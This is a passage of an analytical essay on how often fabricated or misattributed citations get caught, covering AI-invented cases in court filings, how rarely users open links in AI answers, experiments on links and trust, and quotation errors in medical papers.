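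Calculating a catch rate requires the total number of false citations filed, including the ones nobody noticed. Charlotin's count would be 2,334 cases whether courts had caught 90% of about 2,600 affected cases or 5% of about 47,000.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports one documented incident per 41,000 US cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, divided the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so American entries then in the database. As Clio acknowledges, this leaves out the errors nobody caught and includes all the cases in which nobody used AI. The figure gives very little indication of how often an AI-written brief contains an invented case, and none of how often a court would notice.

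Another vendor, Filevine, came closer to an audit. Its *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* describes running the company's software on federal filings from cases in which judges had already identified possible AI errors. The software classed 8.4% of 2,073 citations as severe errors, such as a nonexistent case or a misdescribed ruling. If errors are spread evenly, an opponent who looked up ten random citations in such a filing would find at least one severe error about 58% of the time (1 − 0.916¹⁰ ≈ 0.58). Finding one may be enough to prompt the judge to check the rest.

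But that sample also consists of filings that somebody caught. To measure what courts miss, researchers would have to draw filings at random and look up every citation.

### Who finds the fakes

Three sources on these errors do not show how many were found by opponents and how many by courts. Charlotin's table lists the party, the AI tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not who found the error. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports only that opposing lawyers often point out fake cases and that judges sometimes discover them. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 US cases in which the opponent, the court or both had identified errors in a lawyer's filing, but did not count these groups separately.

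With better records, researchers could estimate how many filings with invented cases neither opponents nor judges caught. Suppose opponents flag 60 such filings, judges separately flag 50, and 30 are on both lists. Opponents then found 30 of the judges' 50, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all such filings, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 80, leaving about 20 that neither group caught.

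This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two searches are independent. In court they usually aren't, because the judge reads the opponent's brief. Obvious fakes are also easier for both the judge and the opponent to find, which would make the estimate of the total too low. A court could reduce the first problem by having a clerk check a sample of filings before the opponent replies.

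### Opponents who do not look

Some lawyers do not check the cases their opponents cite, even though they are supposed to be the most motivated to do so. A ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a lawyer who admitted that he had not reviewed his opponent's cases, some of which did not exist. The judge found this troubling and objected to being left as the final check on the citations.

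Well-resourced opponents also miss fakes. In an immigration appeal published by FindLaw, a lawyer's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. The US Attorney General's answering brief mentioned neither problem. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court ordered an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. In a 2026 Mississippi case, both sides cited invented cases.

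Lawyers have no general duty to check the other side's filings for errors, and their clients pay for the time it takes. In *Obligation to cite check the cases cited by the other side*, law professor Eugene Volokh explains that software speeds up the first pass, but a lawyer still has to examine each error it reports, rule out typos and write up the result. A lawyer with a strong case may reasonably expect to win without doing this.

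I suspect that opponents look up the citations that could hurt their case and skip most of the others. They have to respond to an invented decision that would settle the case, and they can't do that without trying to read it, but they can ignore one that supports a point both sides accept. If I'm right, opponents catch the most dangerous fakes more often than the rest, but their overall catch rate could still be low.

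Checking citations is also getting harder. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT released between 2023 and 2025. The newer versions cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous. Courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case from one later model. An experienced lawyer may know from memory that a supposed landmark is fake, but probably has to look up an obscure case.

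Some courts now reimburse parties for catching fabricated citations. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes a court that ordered the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to cover what the defendant had spent on identifying fabricated citations and seeking sanctions. An opponent who looks up 40 citations and finds them all sound still bears the cost. Other judges rebuke opposing lawyers who miss fabricated citations. Volokh cites *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which appeal judges admonished the opposing lawyers, though much less harshly than the lawyers who had filed the false material.

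### Corrections with new errors

Fake citations are not always corrected after someone catches them. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts a New York foreclosure appeal in which the bank's lawyers discovered that six cases in the other side's opening brief did not exist. The other side blamed citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases in its defence. In its reply brief, it admitted "a serious error" but added still more fake cases. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

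In 2026, after a court caught them citing fake cases, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it, as Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations*.

A less obvious failure occurred in *Leiske v. Kidd*, which a Delaware court decided on 13 November 2026. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), someone pointed out to a lawyer that quotations in his filing did not appear in the decisions he cited. He removed the quotation marks but did not check whether the decisions supported what he had written, and so left the larger error, an inaccurate description of those decisions. The court fined him $2,500.

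Lawyers often describe an invented case as a slip. In the immigration appeal, the lawyer called the two nonexistent cases "typographical errors" and asked to replace them with two others. ICLR's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* describes an English case with five nonexistent authorities, where the excuse was "minor citation errors". If a citation only has a typo in the page number, the reader can still find the case by name. If searching by name also finds nothing, a replacement is a new argument that someone has to check from scratch.

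Courts seem to reward honesty at this stage. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were much less common for those who promptly admitted the error, and more common for those who gave misleading explanations or introduced further errors. Candour may not explain the whole difference, since lawyers with less serious errors may find it easier to admit them, but the finding still gives lawyers a good reason to correct the record quickly.

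### When the judge does not catch it

A judge can also respond to a suspicious filing without checking every citation. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (January 2026), a federal court in Kansas warned a plaintiff who had no lawyer but, according to Charlotin, did not determine whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin's software, PelAIkan, found at least two fabrications and several misdescribed sources.

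Charlotin offers demonstrations of PelAIkan to potential users, so he has an interest in such examples, but it is easy to confirm that a case doesn't exist. The court's choice may have been sensible, since a judge who can reject an argument on other grounds has little reason to check its citations. But it means that even a filing that has drawn a judge's attention can contain fakes the court never identifies. This filing is in the database only because the court raised the subject.

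False material in a judge's order is more serious, because the parties must obey the order and other lawyers may cite it. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in education. An appeals court later found that his order listed 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs although they had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and relied on declarations from four people who "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

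The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated it and removed the original from public access. When the state asked him to restore the original to the record, he refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical". The corrected version still cited a nonexistent case. The news site *Mississippi Today* questioned that citation the same month.

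On 22 October 2026, 15 months later, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction Wingate had since issued and sent the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction. Wingate had explained that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which entered the public record by mistake without his chambers' usual review.

The opponent here checked almost immediately, and a journalist spotted the fake case soon afterwards. But only the judge could decide what to correct. The delay was entirely in the last step of the catch rate, between recognising the error and correcting it.

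A judge can also repeat a lawyer's false citation. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and the judge as the apparent users of AI in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California case with one invented decision and one misdescribed legal rule. The entry suggests that the judge repeated the lawyer's error, although it records the use of AI as implied rather than established. The correction came only on appeal, when the state's Court of Appeal reversed the judgment on 28 May 2026. The winning side has no reason to challenge a false citation that helped it, so the losing side has to spend more money to do so.

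### Whether sanctions make lawyers check

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to make other lawyers more careful, an assumption he now calls naive (Willison 2025). Penalties have since become much harsher. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that suspended an Alabama lawyer from practising before it for three months, removed him from the case, and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000 of the other side's costs. Looking up every case in a brief costs far less, so a lawyer who thought about the risk should check.

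The number of cases rose almost sixteenfold between June 2025 and November 2026, which at first sight suggests that sanctions do not work. But the count depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with false citations left in × share that someone catches and records

If four times as many people used AI and sanctions halved the share of their filings in which they left false citations, the number of recorded cases would still double, even if courts became no better at catching false citations.

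AI use has grown. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports on a study of 4.5 million federal civil lawsuits, which found that suits by people without lawyers have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular and that one complaint in five now contains AI-generated text. Detection has probably also improved, because judges now know what to look for and volunteers search for their rulings.

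Lawyers are also a minority in the database. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries in October 2025, 160 involved people representing themselves, compared with the 114 involving lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers. People who are not lawyers cannot be suspended from the profession. Liu and colleagues add that such people often do not know that AI invents cases, and cannot search commercial databases to find out. The total is therefore a poor test of whether sanctions deter lawyers.

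Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Those four filings may all date from before the first ruling, so they don't necessarily show a failure of deterrence. Ignorance is no longer a convincing explanation for most lawyers. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

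Lack of time is a likelier reason, and lawyers often give it. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer, so many had few colleagues to check a draft. But small firms are common, and we can't tell whether they make more errors without knowing how many of them use AI. A second lawyer's signature does not always help. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a local lawyer took responsibility for a filing's errors but said he had received it at the last minute.

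The number of cases has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, we can infer little from the fall about whether people check citations.

Liu and colleagues seem to contradict him. In their test, the share of invented or mismatched cases fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, and newer models invent fewer references, so better models could well explain part of the decline in 2026.

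The fall may also be smaller than it looks. Charlotin's list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of all its cases date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The third-quarter figure may rise further. Rulings also come well after the filings they concern. The Delaware court fined the two lawyers in November 2026 for a brief from the previous year.

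Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had considered an AI-specific rule but decided that its existing powers were enough to deter misconduct. By contrast, a judge on the District of Columbia's appeals court, quoted by ComplexDiscovery, found that the court's rules gave it little clear authority to punish a lawyer for fabricated citations. The judge thought that striking the brief was a weak response and hurt the innocent client.

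The argument for certification is that it makes people think about checking their citations just before they file. It may help people without lawyers most, since they might otherwise never learn that AI invents cases. It adds less for lawyers, who already vouch for what they sign. Pfefferkorn supports requiring lawyers to declare that they understand AI's faults, but expects some to sign and then file invented cases anyway. Reminders did little for peer reviewers, and a declaration that appears on every filing can soon become routine.

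Florida could test its rule by checking random samples of filings from before and after it took effect. Counting sanctions would not work, because the rule might also make judges check citations more closely and catch more invented cases even while lawyers were filing fewer of them.

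## People who read AI answers with links

Unlike lawyers, who vouch for the citations they file, most people who read an AI answer have no duty to check it. Many chatbots and search engines now put links next to their claims. With one click, a reader can check that the source exists, and it is much easier to start checking whether the source supports the claim. Researchers have measured how often people click these links and how the links affect what people believe.

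### How often people open a source

Most of the AI users in the survey by Xu and colleagues said they always verify the references AI suggests, but records of ordinary users' behavior show far less checking.

The largest set of browsing records comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent, throughout March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. Most summaries cited at least three sources, so people opened roughly one link in 300.

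Pew's method could have missed some clicks. The researchers repeated each search in April to see its summary, which may have changed by then, and they matched clicks only to the first three links. They could also have overcounted, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it towards the summary. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025), Google complained of "a flawed methodology" and said the searches did not represent its traffic. A more typical set of searches might give a figure somewhat different from 1%, but it is unlikely to show that clicking these links is common.

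People also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one). The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and people who type a question may want only a quick answer.

Most people in Pew's data probably had no reason to doubt what they read. Participants in experiments have more reason, especially when researchers ask them to judge the answers. In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots and judged whether the answers were accurate. The instructions did not mention references. The students hovered over links, which often brings up a preview, more than they clicked them. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT,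 at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

The paper does not specify whether these are shares of links or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if 12% is a share of links, the students opened about one link per answer. If it is a share of answers, they opened a link in about one answer in eight. Their average satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. The sample was tiny and the chatbots date from July 2025, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that they were low for all nine.

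Two larger experiments, which also tested how links affect trust, found similar behaviour. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 197 people saw answers with links and hovered over a link in about 10% of them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people clicked a link in about 26% of the tasks that included links. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and clicked on sources much more often.

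| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Everyday Google searches | Visits with a click on a link in the AI summary | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Online experiment, own questions | Answers with a hover over a link | 10% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging ChatGPT's accuracy | Clicks | 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | Online experiment, difficult questions | Tasks with a click on a source | 26% |
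| Kim and colleagues | Thinking aloud in front of a researcher | Clicks on sources | 64% |

The studies measured different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison. People seem to check more when a task feels like a test and someone is watching, so the rates from experiments probably overstate how often people check in everyday use. The 64% is especially unrepresentative because participants in that study also received example prompts, some of which asked ChatGPT for sources.

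Individuals also varied widely around these averages. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. These differences matter more for chatbot answers than for published papers. One careful reader of a paper can report a false citation for everyone else, but a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, and if that person never opens links, nobody will check it.

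Over ten questions, Ding and colleagues found no clear change in how often people checked by hovering, though they had expected a decline. Participants took a median of 17 minutes, so this does not show what happens after months of using a chatbot.

### Questioning the chatbot

Users can also check an answer by asking the chatbot about it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from two collections of real conversations, one that people had shared publicly and one that people had agreed to contribute to research. A language model sorted the messages by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it by disputing something or offering a correction.

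In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these. That is much higher than the click rates, but it doesn't measure how often users looked up sources, because the records don't include clicks or searches in other tabs. A user who opened every source, found no problems and moved on would be counted as accepting the answer. Writing "Are you sure?" would count as checking it, even if the user simply believed the reply.

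The 28.7% also leaves out everyone who read an answer and left without replying. Many of the challenges probably had nothing to do with sources. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were among the most likely to contain a lot of checking and challenging, and a user who reports that code does not run is challenging the answer without checking a source.

Most of these answers had no link to open. Only 1.33% contained a written web address, while 31.9% seemed to invoke research, experts or some other authority. A person reviewed a small sample of the latter group and found that about a third were false matches, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% probably understates how often users saw links, because the saved records had lost some of them. Among answers from Perplexity, a search tool, that appeared to cite something, about 40% had no source left in the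 record.

As with clicking, much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. Biswas and Lin found that this concentration mostly reflected differences between conversations, and that one challenge did little to make another more likely later in the same conversation.

In *Who says that's true?*, a small study by Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 30 people used both Google and a chatbot to resolve everyday dilemmas about science, health and food. Almost none asked the chatbot for evidence or why it had chosen its sources. Many checked whether it had represented those sources accurately, but they often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information.

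The researchers present comparing an answer with the page it cites as a weaker check than opening several sources and comparing them. They are right about judging whether a claim is true, because a chatbot can accurately summarise a one-sided selection of pages. But comparing the answer with the cited page is the right check for catching a misattributed citation. The results from larger groups suggest that most people do not make that comparison.

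### Links as a sign of quality

If people rarely open links, the links may mainly make an answer look well supported. Ding and colleagues tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice, received answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no links, one link or five links. Some of those who saw links got relevant ones from a web search, while the rest got unrelated ones taken from other participants' questions.

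Answers without links had an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one link and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one link and five was not statistically significant, so most of the increase in trust came from having any link at all.

The random links were this experiment's closest equivalent to misattributed citations, since they led to real pages that did not support the answer. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no links, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones. Random links therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no links.

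Ding and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that links raise trust even when they are random. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the 0.13-point increase has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the analysis treated 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten. The experiment does show that people did not trust answers with irrelevant links noticeably less than answers with no links, which is a problem if links are supposed to help people catch errors.

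Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Human Trust in AI Search*. In a large preregistered experiment, whose plan they set out before collecting the data, they found that links raised trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

People who hovered over links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues tended to trust the answers less. Doubt may have led them to hover, or what they saw may have caused the doubt. Surprisingly, people who hovered over a random link did not trust the next few answers any less. Hovering showed only the web address, and people hovered on just 193 answers in the whole experiment, so a modest loss of trust could have gone undetected. But if finding a bad link really doesn't lower people's trust in later answers, it will not prompt them to check the other links.

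### Sources that expose a wrong answer

Other experiments have found that sources make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues ran the most informative one, also preregistered, with 308 US adults in August 2024. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included three links, and half included a paragraph of explanation.

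The table shows the results for answers without an explanation.

| | No sources | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed with a correct answer | 67% | 73% |
| People agreed with a wrong answer | 78% | 68% |
| Rating of how well Theta justified a wrong answer (1–7) | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in their own final answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and slightly increased agreement with correct ones. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers, and 77% of people still agreed with a wrong answer when it came with both an explanation and sources.

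All the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, the pages it linked to therefore tended not to support what it had said. These were in effect misattributed citations, so the experiment gives a rough idea of how well ordinary people catch them.

People did not catch many of Theta's wrong answers by checking the links. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, people opened at least one source in a quarter of the tasks (154 of 616). They then gave the right answer in only 37% of those tasks, or about 57, which is 9% of the 616.

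Even the 37% overstates what people learned from the pages. People who had sources but did not open them still got 24% of these questions right, and people who had no sources got about 20% right. Those who clicked may also have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. But some may have opened only one of the three pages and missed the one with the answer. Tasks with a click took an average of 2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1 minutes without, and an extra minute is not much time to find a fact on an unfamiliar page.

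In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 US adults nine questions each, with answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. A third of the answers were accurate, a third contained a minor fabrication and a third a major one. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question, and a third group had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

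| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | Answer only | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor inventions | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major inventions | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer by similar amounts, no matter who ran the search. People who searched for themselves also rated accurate answers higher, so the results helped them judge both accurate and false answers better rather than just making them more suspicious.

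The improvement was modest given how easy the researchers had made the task. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, yet people who had them still rated answers with minor inventions above the midpoint of the scale. People who enjoy analytical thinking were more confident in all their ratings, but they were better than others only at spotting major inventions.

The search results also lowered people's average overall rating of the AI, from 3.55 out of 5 to about 3.3. A company that helps its users find errors may therefore make its product less popular, although users who want to verify something might appreciate the help.

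### How both findings can hold

Links can raise trust in bad answers by making them look better supported, even to people who never open the links. They can also help people reject a bad answer if the reader looks at the linked page and it contains the information needed to expose the error.

The random links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues led to no useful evidence, so any gain in trust had to come from appearance. Nahar and colleagues instead showed participants results from a separate Google search, which were independent of the AI's answer and hard to miss. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's own links will protect its users equally well.

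Kim and colleagues found both effects in their experiment. When Theta's wrong answers came with sources, people were less likely to accept them but thought they were better justified. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, while 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked pages.

The studies also measured different outcomes. A trust rating records how much someone trusts an answer, and there is no correct rating to compare it with. Kim and colleagues recorded whether people accepted an answer that was definitely wrong. Links can increase trust without making people accept more wrong answers, so higher trust ratings do not establish that links cause more errors.

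Whether links do more good than harm depends largely on how many people open them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 readers would reject a false claim that had no link. If the claim links to a page that does not support it, 60% of the readers who open the link reject the claim, but only 25% of the others do, because the link reassures some of them. About 34 of the 100 then reject the claim if 26% open the link, but only about 25 do if 1% open it. With these numbers, the link helps only if more than one reader in seven opens it.

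Readers who don't click are as reassured by a fabricated citation as by a misattributed one. Kim and colleagues used only real sources, but they warn that broken or worthless links might make answers look more trustworthy without helping people judge them. They suggest placing sources above the explanation so people notice them. Participants in their experiment clicked slightly less often when an explanation was present, though the difference could have been due to chance.

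### Whether warnings make people check

If people miss bad citations mainly because they do not open sources, one possible remedy is to warn them that AI makes mistakes. Researchers at Boston University tried this with students, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. They warned the students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use ChatGPT for both kinds of task.

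Students warned about source summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's work on that task. The warning made no significant difference on the mathematics task, where few students checked anything. Some said they already trusted AI to do mathematics. Others said they had too little time under the limits the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

This result is more encouraging for source-checking than the earlier ones, in which warnings and reminders did little to help peer reviewers or people searching for rare targets. People can choose to open sources more often, whereas a warning cannot make a hidden target easier to see. The Boston warning also described a specific fault, while a general reminder to be careful leaves people to guess what might be wrong.

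Scientific American reports that the increase in checking was statistically significant but not how large it was, and a significant increase from a low rate can still leave most summaries unchecked. The students also did the tasks soon after the warning, so the effect might fade in ordinary use. The finding is also about how often students checked, not how many errors they recognised. Many of the chemistry students at Michigan handed in false references even though they had to check every one.

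Some evidence suggests that warnings can also improve recognition. Nahar and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, from 2024, in which warnings helped people distinguish what AI had made up from what was accurate.

Mathematics is a useful comparison because the students received a warning about it too, but their existing trust and lack of time outweighed the risk they knew about. Trust or time pressure could also outweigh a warning about sources. As chatbots invent fewer references, users will see more links that work and find warnings about false links less believable. Lawyers who file invented cases already commonly blame deadlines.

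Rewards and feedback may help where warnings do not. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. According to Scientific American, both measures made people less likely to defer to faulty AI, but neither stopped them altogether. Ordinary users are rarely paid to open a link, and they may never find out that they accepted a false citation.

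## Real sources that do not support the claim

Even readers who open a link may stop as soon as the page loads, and so miss a misattributed citation.

### One citation, two checks

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, a lawyer dealt with invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve".

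An existence check on this citation takes about a minute. The case name, the date (3 May 2002) and the Westlaw number all belong to a real decision of the same court. The support check requires reading that decision, which the judge did. Will (2026) explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle. The lawyer had assured the court that his authorities were real and supported his arguments, but an existence check would have confirmed only the first of these claims.

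Quotation marks make it easier to check whether a decision supports a claim, because a checker can search for the exact words. In an earlier case, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) could not find a quotation in the decision a party had cited for it, or in any other decision. Deleting the quotation marks made the errors in *Leiske* harder to catch, because a failed search proves little about a paraphrase.

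### An invented disease with a real reference

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how false information gets into language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and credited the Galactic Triad with funding. At least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

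That November the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of dark circles under the eyes. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited one of the preprints. The reference gave the right authors, title and web address, so it would have passed a check that the source existed. The journal retracted the study after the hoax came to light, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). The preprint server withdrew the hoax preprint *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it.

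Even a checker who compared the study's sentence with the abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) might have passed this citation, because the abstract appears to support it. The abstract describes a randomised trial with fifty participants and reads like many others. Its only scientific clue that something is wrong is that the "blue light" had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The checker would have had to read past the abstract to find the jokes.

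Three authors and the journal's reviewers and editor all missed or ignored the signs that a cited source was a hoax. We can't infer from one paper how often that happens. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers stopped other manuscripts that cited the hoax, but nobody would know if they had.

### How often published papers misreport their sources

Medical researchers have studied misattribution since the 1980s under the name *quotation error*, where a "quotation" is any statement that a paper attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 such statements with the works cited. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source.

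One serious error was a claim that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span. The sources cited for it never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so a paper with 40 references makes about 62 attributed statements. At these rates, about ten of those statements would be wrong, five of them seriously. By comparison, only about 2% of recent papers contain a fabricated reference. Misattribution by human authors is therefore a much larger problem in the literature than fabrication by AI, although readers can find the misattributed source and correct the error.

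Most of the studies looked at peer-reviewed articles after publication, so authors, reviewers and editors had all let these errors through. The figures do not give a catch rate, because nobody counted the errors that reviewers had removed.

The same two researchers had published higher rates ten years earlier. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4% and serious errors at 11.9%. They found no improvement over four decades, and the later total is lower because they changed how they counted. Some of the underlying studies reported only how many references they had checked, but a reference cited three times can be misreported three times. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of statements in those studies. When they applied the same correction to the 28 older studies, the total fell to 17.0%. *Accuracy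 of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, which also counted statements rather than references, reports a similar 14.5%.

The correction may have gone slightly too far. Studies that needed it had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for those that did not. Error rates also vary widely between studies, and the rate in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 5% to 46%. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular field or journal, but a field with hardly any errors would be surprising.

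### Citing without reading

Some authors misreport a work because they have never read it. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how common this is by studying misprints. A famous 1973 physics paper had 4,300 citations, and 196 of them contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to mistype a four-digit page number the same way by chance, so most of these authors must have copied the reference from someone else's list.

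The simplest estimate assumes that the first person to make each misprint had read the paper and that everyone who repeated it had not. That makes 45 readers out of 196, or 23%. But people who copy a reference can also introduce new misprints. In a fuller model, each new author reads the original with probability R and otherwise copies the reference from a paper that already cites it. In both cases the author may add a fresh misprint. This leads to

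R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

where D is the number of different misprints, T the total number of misprints and N the number of citations. With the figures above, R is 22%. It falls to 17% if the first citation was correct and misprints took time to build up. Simkin and Roychowdhury settle on about 20%.

Critics objected that someone can read a paper and still copy the reference to save typing. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously prove that people who copy a reference have not read the paper, but they consider this the most natural assumption. The assumption is less natural today because careful readers import ready-made references from websites, misprints included. Their main example is an unusually famous paper that many physicists probably know from textbooks, although a dozen other papers showed very similar patterns.

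On the other hand, their definition of a reader is generous, since it includes anyone who took the reference from a reliable database. I would not rely on the 20%, but the repeated misprints are good evidence that copying was widespread. Earlier counts also varied widely. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2005) mention one study in which 23% of citing papers repeated an error and another in which six out of seven did.

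An author who copies a reference along with someone else's description of the work hasn't checked whether the source supports the claim, and neither has anyone who copies from that author. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI systems may spread the resulting errors further, because these systems depend on the same literature.

### Unsupported citations in AI answers

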